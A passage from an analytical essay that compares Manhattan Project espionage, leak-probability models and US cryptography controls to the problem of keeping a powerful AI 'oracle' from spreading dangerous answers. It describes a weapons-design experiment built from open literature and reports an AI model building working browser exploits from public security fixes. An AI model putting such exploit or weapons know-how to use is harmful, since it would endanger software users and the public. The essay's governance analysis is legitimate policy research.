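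The other two, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, were soldiers. Greenglass was a machinist who passed information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Seborer was an electrical technician whom the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified only in 2019. A *New York Times* article then suggested that he had probably known more than the other three. Carr disagrees, for reasons that favour compartments. Only the scientific staff at Los Alamos could discuss the work freely, and everyone else was told only what their tasks required. Seborer would have known the electrical circuit that set off the detonators and probably little about the rest of the bomb. The rules had gaps, since staff could leave a safe open during working hours if somebody with access to its contents was watching it, but they seem to have made Seborer a much less useful spy than Fuchs.

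Other spies worked elsewhere. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes Clarence Hiskey, a project chemist whom American investigators had identified years before the public heard of any atomic spy. Russell McNutt supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge, and George Koval also spied on the project. Alan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo reported on the allied reactor work in Canada, and May also delivered 162 micrograms of uranium-235. In the summer of 1944 a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, left a package of secret project documents and hurried away. The Soviets wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was.

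Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union in total, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. That is enough to convey the design of machinery and factories as well as how a bomb works.

### What the security officers believed

The official wartime history of the project gives a very different impression. According to the totals quoted in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, counterintelligence agents handled over 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorised people, as well as about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage.

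Most of the 1,500 cases seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235 and contrasted it with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless. A more worrying report, described by the Nuclear Museum, correctly gave the name and location of a secret city and mentioned Oppenheimer as its director. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a reminder that the Espionage Act might apply to them.

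The history stated that prompt action in each espionage case had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes this passage and dates it to 1944, but it may be later. Groves did not commission the history until late 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, and a *New York Times* article that Batvinis (2014) reposted as *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* dates the security volume to December 1945.

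How wrong the officers were depends on the date. In late 1944 Hall had only just volunteered, and Fuchs had been at Los Alamos for a few months. By December 1945 Moscow already had the design of the implosion bomb. Either way, the officers could judge their success only by the cases they had found. They had investigated ministers and hotel guests (one agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years), but they could not count the spies they had missed. An oracle's operator who logged every question and reader would have the same difficulty, because a log can record who read an answer but not whom they told.

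### The Smyth Report

Groves himself was responsible for the largest release of information about the bomb, an administrative and scientific history of the project that he commissioned from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who advised it. The War Department released the history on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to the Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, though some accounts say 11 August. The preface to the book, later titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), is dated 1 July, about two weeks before the first test. In the preface, Smyth warned readers that secrecy had affected the book's details and general emphasis.

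The man who had read everyone's mail published a history of the project partly because he and his colleagues thought the public in a democracy ought to know something about such an important weapon. They also expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents easily anyway.

Their third, tactical reason was that a single official account would establish what people could and could not discuss. Reporters were already investigating, and tens of thousands of former employees knew parts of the story. Groves worried that uncontrolled leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress", and in his foreword he threatened severe penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed or sought more information.

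The report was still useful to Soviet engineers. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, writes that they used it as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems and a textbook for the thousands of people drafted into the Soviet project. Even its omissions helped, because they suggested which approaches probably would not work. Groves had guarded the most advanced technical details, while his critics thought a general outline of the American programme would save a rival more time. Gordin judges that in the late 1940s the critics were "more right than wrong".

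Neither side of that argument knew about the spies. The stolen papers and Smyth's book probably helped the Soviets in different ways. Soviet intelligence presumably had to restrict the papers to a few trusted scientists, whereas anyone could read the book. The papers filled some of the gaps that Smyth had left.

Pressure for openness continued after the report because scientists wanted to return to normal research and contractors wanted to publish their wartime work. Richard Tolman's committee produced the first declassification guides by the end of March 1946, but its reviewers released only about 500 documents that year, which many outside scientists thought insignificant.

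### How much time did spying save?

The Department of Energy estimates that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by "at least 12-18 months". If that is right, the Soviet Union would otherwise have first tested a bomb between August 1950 and February 1951, or later. Spying would have shortened the gap between the first American and Soviet tests by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

Without any spies, most of the interval would have remained, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* likewise concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by itself within a few years. The stolen design was useful for more than the calculations it saved. Soviet scientists received it from two sources, which reassured them that it was not American disinformation. The scientists' leaders had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed, and Stalin wanted to copy the American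 route because he considered it the fastest and most reliable.

Wellerstein is more sceptical about estimating how much time the stolen information saved. He points out that Soviet scientists did not entirely trust it and repeated all of the work independently. They also had to work out for themselves most of the process for making the bomb's material, and making it was the bulk of the job. Having an answer to check still saves time, because the person checking knows what to look for, but nobody can rerun the Soviet project without Fuchs to measure how much.

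Whether a year or so counts as a serious loss depends on what secrecy was supposed to achieve. In the late 1940s many scientists argued that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. They thought the American monopoly could not last because any country could study the same physics. By that standard, secrecy failed at Hiroshima and would have failed there even without spies. Wellerstein explains that generals such as Groves had a more modest aim. They expected other countries to get the bomb eventually and wanted to make the process slower and more expensive. Judged by that aim, the spies did some damage, shortening the delay by perhaps a year and a half.

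### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that N people know a secret, that each has a chance p of leaking it in any one year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. All of them keep quiet for t years with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself Nt times. When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly exp(−p), so the chance of complete silence is exp(−pNt). The chance of at least one leak is therefore

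P = 1 − exp(−pNt).

The risk of a leak depends only on person-years, the number of people who know the secret multiplied by the number of years they know it. A secret known to 100 people for 50 years is as likely to leak as one known to 5,000 people for one year.

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a close relative of this formula to argue that large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon have come to light. He estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it happened:

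- The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 people over six years, gives 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks per million people per year.
- The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gives 4.20 × 10⁻⁶, with 6,700 people over 25 years.
- The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests gives 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, with 500 people over six years. That is about 60 times the PRISM rate.

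Grimes's formula hardly differs from the simple one for groups of a few thousand, but it does for large groups. He uses 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that somebody leaks within a year, as the yearly rate of failure. That number can't exceed one, so even an enormous group needs about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. For a supposed plot by 714,000 drug company employees to hide a cure for cancer, he gets 3.17 years, while the simple formula gives about one. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same underlying rate but counts in weeks, and gives 45 weeks for a somewhat larger group of drug companies. Most of the drop from three years comes from the change of unit, which doesn't affect the simple formula.

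Grimes also had to correct the 2016 paper. Its original version allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. His *Correction* (2016) fixed this and left the results for groups of constant size unchanged.

The Manhattan Project allows a comparison because historians have identified many of its spies, and *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives employment figures. The natural estimate of p is the number of leakers divided by the number of person-years. Seven of the spies named above worked on the project in the United States: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Seborer, Hiskey, McNutt and Koval. Employment peaked at 125,310. If the project had employed that many people for all three years to August 1945, it would have had about 376,000 person-years, which gives p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. The real workforce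 was smaller for most of that time, so the rate per employee was somewhat higher.

Los Alamos alone gives a much higher rate. It had a couple of thousand staff at most and was open for about 2.4 years before the end of the war. Four spies in 4,800 person-years gives p = 8.3 × 10⁻⁴. This is probably too high, because Wellerstein's staff figure covers only contractors' employees and at least two of the spies were soldiers.

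| Basis for the rate | p per person per year | Chance of a leak, 1,000 people over 10 years | Time until a leak is as likely as not, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes, lowest (PRISM) | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% | 169 years |
| Manhattan Project, all staff | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% | 37 years |
| Grimes, highest (FBI) | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% | 2.8 years |
| Los Alamos only | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Over 99.9% | 10 months |

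If an oracle's operator showed a dangerous answer to 1,000 vetted people, the lowest rate would suggest that the answer was fairly safe for a decade, and the highest that it would leak within a year or two. Much of this range seems to come from who is counted as knowing the secret. The PRISM estimate counts the agency's entire staff, and the project-wide estimate counts bricklayers and cooks at Oak Ridge, most of whom had no idea what they were helping to build. The two higher rates come from groups much closer to the secret. For people who understand what they are hiding, a yearly leak rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per person looks more realistic than Grimes's four in a million, though this rests on very few cases.

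The rates also measure different kinds of leak. Grimes's whistle-blowers told the public, while the Manhattan Project's spies secretly told one foreign government. Counting every wartime case of loose talk as a leak would raise the project-wide rate to about 0.4 per cent per person per year, more than 200 times the rate for spies. The model also treats Seborer and Fuchs as equal, although a single leak does not give away a whole weapon.

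It also assumes that people decide independently. In one sense the Los Alamos spies did, since Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass worked there at the same time without knowing of one another's spying. But they shared a political cause, and some were recruited through their families. Greenglass worked for his brother-in-law, and Seborer's spy ring almost certainly included two of his brothers. Shared influences like these make leaks cluster. Suppose that one kind of project produces two leakers on average. If everyone decides independently, about 14 per cent of such projects will have no leak. If half of them contain a network that produces four leakers on average and the other half contain nobody inclined to leak, the overall average is the same, but just over half will have no leak. An operator who estimates p from past cases could therefore be too pessimistic about a group without such a network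 and far too optimistic about a group with one.

Grimes deliberately left theft by outsiders out of the formula, along with discovery by anyone who was not part of the secret. For a nuclear secret, the formula therefore omits inference and independent rediscovery, which probably did more than spies to spread the hydrogen bomb. Limiting N does not slow either of them. Nor does a burglar or hacker need a disloyal insider to copy the files.

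Finally, the data come only from secrets that got out. Grimes accepts that this could make his estimates of p too high, since an organisation that kept its secret perfectly would not be in his sample, but he thinks his generous figures for N more than compensate. The Manhattan Project figure has an error in the other direction, because it counts only identified spies. Seborer was not added until 2019. Historians also spent years looking for another Los Alamos spy, code-named Perseus, who Carr says probably never existed. But the stranger who left the package at the Soviet consulate in 1944 was real, and he is missing from the calculation unless he was one of the seven.

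## Did secrecy or scarce material slow the spread of the bomb?

A government that had stolen a complete description of the atomic bomb still couldn't build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either took reactors or enrichment plants that few countries could afford in the 1940s. The bomb may therefore have spread slowly more because the material was scarce than because the design was secret. If so, its slow spread is weak evidence that secrecy could contain an oracle's dangerous answers, since many of them would need no scarce material.

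### Uranium, clay and iron

In March 1946 a State Department committee and its advisers, including Oppenheimer, proposed international control of atomic energy in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They thought control was feasible because nobody could make nuclear explosives on a useful scale without uranium. They wrote that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron or some other common material". They counted knowledge as part of the American monopoly, but they expected the monopoly to end anyway and thought that sharing knowledge would only end it sooner.

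Wellerstein holds a similar view today. In an interview reported in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, he said it wasn't clear that secrecy did much more than "slow things down a little bit", or that it was very effective even at that. He prefers measures that physically constrain weapons programmes.

Plutonium and enriched uranium have to be manufactured, and they are scarce partly because few people know how to make them. This is the main weakness of the argument that scarce material, rather than secrecy, slowed the spread of the bomb. Pakistan seems to have learned about enrichment through A. Q. Khan, who had worked for the European enrichment company URENCO. Keeping production methods secret helps keep the material scarce, so those methods may deserve more protection than bomb designs.

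Controls on material can also depend on secrecy. After the war the Western allies tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. This left the Soviet Union with poor ore, which would have made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build but was good enough for making plutonium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen information about the plutonium bomb therefore undermined the attempt to control the ore.

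Secrecy can also send a rival down the wrong path, as it helped to do when German scientists gave up on graphite. And scientists who can't read about other people's failures have to repeat them. But we can't tell how many years secrecy delayed the spread of the bomb, because every country that tried to build one was short of both material and information at the same time.

### A bomb designed from the library

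An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory came close to separating the effect of information from that of material. By the early 1960s American analysts worried about the "Nth country", their term for whichever state got the bomb next. In the spring of 1964 Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year.

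The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government will release about the Nth Country Experiment. The physicists had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that a handful of such weapons could change a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature, run calculations on the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. They still held Q clearances, because whatever they worked out would be born secret. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, because its members feared that a weapons designer's raised eyebrow would tell the physicists whether they were on the right track.

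The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took about three. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966 and held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They had picked the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results, so a team of the same ability might have finished sooner.

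Nobody built the device. Dobson and Selden spent months briefing cleared officials and heard the verdict on their design only after their last talk at Livermore. By Dobson's account, the veteran designer James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. Most of the reviewers' critique is still secret. According to the Nuclear Museum, some experts doubted that the pair should have been so confident, but the deletions make it hard to tell why.

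The experiment supports the material argument quite well. The design took about three person-years, while the team's report put the cost of plutonium plants at around $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. But Frank put the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three could have done it. They also had two decades of published research to draw on, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

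When the Department of Energy released the report, its reviewers cut the whole bibliography, even though every item in it was public. Presumably they thought a list of the publications that had helped would save another team a good deal of reading. The government had made much the same argument against *The Progressive*.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, tried something similar by himself. He had no plutonium either, but he used public documents to write a physics paper on how to design an atomic bomb. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him no classified information and graded the paper an A. The paper shows how much one student could learn in a library, but a grade is much weaker evidence that a design would work than a review by weapons designers.

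### Skill that documents don't carry

Neither the Livermore physicists nor Phillips had to make anything, so their work provides little evidence about another possible barrier, tacit knowledge. This is skill that exists in people and not in "words, equations, or diagrams". MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied its role in weapons work in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists compare it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions.

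Weapons designers interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that even the best computer simulations did not replace human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers at the time, and many were retiring. The wartime physicists had underestimated how hard it would be to design the bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the design work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing thousands of people.

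MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the American bomb and took longer than the Americans had taken to build the original, even though the Soviets had Fuchs's description and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. I don't think these cases prove much about skill on their own, because both countries also had to build a nuclear industry soon after a ruinous war.

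Livermore's early history is a clearer case, because neither secrecy nor scarce material contributed to its failures. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, recalls that the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests still failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. Livermore was trying out unfamiliar designs, which explains some of the trouble.

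Pakistan may be an even better example. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China gave it a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. The gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the thing. (Pakistan may also have wanted a production line more than two bombs.)

Dennis concludes that a lack of skill slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it. The barrier also falls over time as manufacturers build the skill into equipment. In the early days of PCR, a method of copying DNA, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now it can buy a machine. MacKenzie and Spinardi also caution that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly.

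### Three kinds of answer

An oracle's dangerous answers differ in what else a reader would need in order to use them.

Some of an oracle's answers would still require rare materials to use, as a nuclear weapon design does. Governments can watch for plants that produce these materials and restrict exports, so a leaked answer does limited damage and secrecy doesn't have to be perfect. But an answer that makes the materials easier to produce removes that barrier, so an operator should probably guard it more closely than a design that needs them.

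Other answers would take skill to use, for example in handling dangerous chemicals or microbes. A stolen document can't supply that skill, but an oracle could answer follow-up questions, look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. The Livermore committee banned even raised eyebrows to keep its physicists from getting this kind of feedback. The user would still have to practise, though perhaps with far fewer failures, and the oracle might also design equipment that needed less skill. We can't learn from nuclear history how much difference this would make, because no weapons programme had such a teacher. But that history does suggest that an operator should worry about a long run of innocent-looking follow-up questions as well as the first answer.

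The remaining answers can be used at once. A mathematical proof needs no factory, and exploiting a flaw in a widely used program takes only a computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an example from October 2026. An AI model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. It worked out where to look for flaws from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

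Secrecy is the main protection against answers like these, because a reader needs nothing else to cause harm. But the secrecy may not need to last long. Unlike the physics of fission, a software flaw can be repaired, and knowledge of it loses most of its value once users install the repair.

### How soon would another AI find the same answer?

Keeping an answer secret doesn't stop a second AI system from working it out. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are the hardest to control. After releasing one, a developer can't monitor what people ask it or take it back.

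*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index of AI progress. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

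Tests of computer attack skills mostly show longer gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute published one set of these tests in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| What the tests measured | Date of estimate | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
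| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber ability overall (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The table is only a rough guide to how long an oracle's secret would last. A benchmark score averages over many questions, and two models with the same average can differ widely on any one of them. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026. As Raschka notes, laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give the owner of an unreleased oracle a longer lead than the table shows.

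The nearest rival may be another AI company rather than an open model, and it may already have an answer that the first company is keeping secret. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Somebody also has to ask the right question. If ten groups have a capable enough model, and each has a 5 per cent chance per month of finding a particular answer, the chance that at least one finds it within a month is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The average wait is about two and a half months on top of the capability lag. If the oracle's owner then announces that an answer exists, and this raises each group's chance to 30 per cent, the chance that at least one finds it within a month rises to 97 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the Livermore physicists were helped in the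 same way by knowing before they started that the problem had a solution.

### Is the nuclear comparison any good?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and the ones she cites on secrecy are mostly sceptical of it. Katja Grace found that Szilard's campaign for secrecy had at best limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord argued that key ideas would leak from an AI project even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, so developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope of a long lead. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe thought that secrecy could damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

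AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. This is a good argument against regulating all of AI as a weapon, but a weaker one against restricting particular answers, which can be as narrow as a weapon design. AI's generality still makes such restrictions difficult in practice, because the same system produces both harmless and dangerous answers, and somebody has to tell them apart.

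The commentary also argues that a country either has a bomb or doesn't, while the value of AI rises by degrees, though it allows that superintelligence might be an exception. Single answers from the oracle are often closer to the bomb in this respect, since an attack on a program usually works or doesn't.

The most damaging objection to the nuclear analogy is that AI has no equivalent of uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them into China despite export controls, better algorithms reduce the need for them, and anyone can copy a finished model. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review reply that chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them to some extent. But they concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that a released model has no nuclear parallel. If the objection is right, secrecy would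 work less well for an oracle than the slow spread of the bomb suggests, because the scarcity of uranium also slowed that spread.

Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds. She argues that even where the two technologies differ, it can supply concepts such as deterrence, make radical proposals easier to discuss and show what won't work, such as a successful nuclear policy that would fail for AI. This is fair, though it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. It also doesn't solve the problem, acknowledged by several of the reviewed authors, that the nuclear age happened only once and nobody can rerun it without the secrecy.

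## What happened when the US government tried to restrict code-breaking research?

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, is probably the best available test of nuclear-style secrecy when there is no material like uranium to control. Code-breaking methods are mathematics, so anyone with enough talent can look for one, and whoever finds it needs only a computer to use it. The US government has tried to restrict this kind of knowledge since the 1970s, mostly at the urging of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own.

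Most of the disputes concern *public-key cryptography*, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. In the best-known system, RSA, the recipient picks two prime numbers and publishes their product. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so the product is 33. To send the number 4, someone raises it to a published power, here 3, divides the result by 33 and sends the remainder. Since 4³ is 64, the remainder is 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret power, here 7, divides by 33 again and gets back 4 as the remainder.

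Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the secret power. Real systems use primes about 300 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to split their product. Such a method would threaten banking, private messages and software updates worldwide.

### Secret mathematics at GCHQ and IBM

The British agency GCHQ, the NSA's counterpart, invented public-key cryptography first, in secret. James Ellis showed in a 1970 internal paper that it was possible. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found a method in 1973 that is essentially RSA, and his colleague Malcolm Williamson worked out in 1974 how two people could agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ shared the work with the NSA but kept it from the public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

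| Secret result at GCHQ | Open rediscovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis, the general idea, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, Stanford, 1976 | 6 years |
| Cocks, the RSA method, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, MIT, 1977 | 4 years |
| Williamson, key agreement, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

Researchers outside GCHQ reached the same results without espionage. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography along with their own method, and the MIT group then found RSA within months, perhaps because they now knew from that work what to look for. After 1977, GCHQ's main remaining secret was that it had made these discoveries first.

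Another secret from the same years lasted much longer. In 1974 IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the federal Data Encryption Standard discovered how to attack ciphers by tracking how small changes in a message alter its coded form. The NSA already knew the technique, now called differential cryptanalysis, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the story in 1994.

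IBM's secret therefore lasted about 16 years. Its designers had quietly strengthened the standard against the attack, so users were protected without knowing the attack existed. This is the strongest example in favor of secrecy in the history of code-breaking. But few people outside government studied such ciphers in the 1970s, which made the secret easier to keep.

### Secrecy orders for inventors

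The government's oldest formal power over private inventions works through the patent office. During the Second World War, the government issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications. Each order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or seeking a patent abroad. Officials lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

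In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross found that the secrecy orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also made it harder to bring inventions to market and slowed later inventions that would have built on them. Firms that had received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after most of the orders had ended.

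So a temporary restriction had a lasting effect on what companies chose to work on. The effect may not be the same size in AI research, since the orders were most common in fields such as radar, where peace would have changed firms' plans anyway. But the result suggests that the harm from a research pause can continue after the pause ends.

Congress made the wartime system permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defence agency concludes that disclosing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security", the patent office must order the applicant to keep it secret. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and face a $10,000 fine or two years in prison. The Act also lets inventors claim compensation, whereas the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule offers none to someone who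 only has to stay silent about a discovery.

The Act applies only when someone files a patent application, so it cannot stop a mathematician who simply publishes a result.

In April 1978 the patent office sent secrecy orders to two sets of inventors working on cryptography. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had designed a cheap scrambler for voice radio. Davida's university protested, the press took up both cases, and the government withdrew his order after about two months and Nicolai's after about six. A secrecy order is much harder to sustain when the inventor complains in public, which the order does not entirely prevent.

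In January 1987 the patent office issued a secrecy order covering an identification scheme by Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had already described the scheme at conferences in several countries. The inventors were not American and had done the work abroad, yet they could be punished under the order for disclosing it. Officials rescinded the order within days.

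### The voluntary review of papers

Most cryptographers wanted to publish their work, with or without a patent. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' society IEEE that its cryptography meetings might break arms export law. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had offered to post their RSA paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. MIT held back the copies for several months while its lawyers reviewed the risk, then let the three men send them.

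Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, argued publicly that unrestricted publication could damage national security, and the agency considered asking for a law to control it. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group of academics and officials to look for a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors could still refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

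The system worked quietly for several years because the NSA objected to very few papers. In 1989, the agency objected to a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle of Xerox. Xerox withheld the paper, but someone who had received a review copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The leak showed that one person could defeat the system, just as one letter had ended the *Progressive* case.

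Voluntary review has an advantage over a secrecy order because the NSA has to persuade people who understand the subject. But it also depends on authors caring about the NSA's good opinion. Many American professors probably did in 1981, but researchers at a foreign laboratory would not.

### Export controls and the Bernstein case

Until the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, so American companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Officials generally allowed only weak versions, commonly limited to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected this way in eight days, using his institute's spare computers.

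The rules also produced some absurd distinctions. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing the source code of several ciphers, which anyone abroad could type into a computer, but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a *hash function*, which reduces data to a short fingerprint, into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. Hash functions needed no such licence, so Snuffle showed that the legal boundary between them and ciphers had little basis in mathematics. Bernstein sued in 1995 to challenge the rules.

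The trial judge ruled for Bernstein. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. It held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint when applied to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards, such as prompt court review.

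Later accounts often get this ruling wrong. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal paper on restricting dangerous AI, write that the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, is speech. The majority expressly left that question open because Bernstein's claim concerned source code. Mark and Scher are right that the ruling isn't binding, but the reason is that the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and the trial court dismissed what was left of the suit in 2003. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger that the First Amendment protects source code, and it never withdrew that ruling.

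The export rules failed mainly because foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and American companies complained about losing sales to them. The rules also caused harm after they ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old, weak export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

These controls restricted patents, publication or export after somebody had found a result. None of them stopped anyone from doing research. The restrictions reported in 2026 go further because they also cover the search for results.

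### The weaknesses found in 2026

Two different discoveries became public within a week, and it is easy to confuse them.

On 30 November Anthropic published an attack, found with AI, on certain kinds of *lattice-based cryptography*. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie some of the main *post-quantum* systems, which are meant to resist attack by future quantum computers. The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten the systems now in use. Because Anthropic had published the mathematics, independent cryptographers could check it and tell people not to worry.

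The other discovery is still secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found these "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they don't affect the federal post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

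The companies have not named the affected systems, but Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the problem, told people to assume it affected "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These were the two main families of public-key systems in use before the post-quantum ones.

The following table gives the sequence and the basis for each part.

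| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | The companies and the Trump administration begin private talks about AI and encryption | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's AI cryptography research almost stops | Unnamed sources |
| 30 November | The press reports that OpenAI has told staff to keep its AI away from code-breaking mathematics | A message seen by a reporter |
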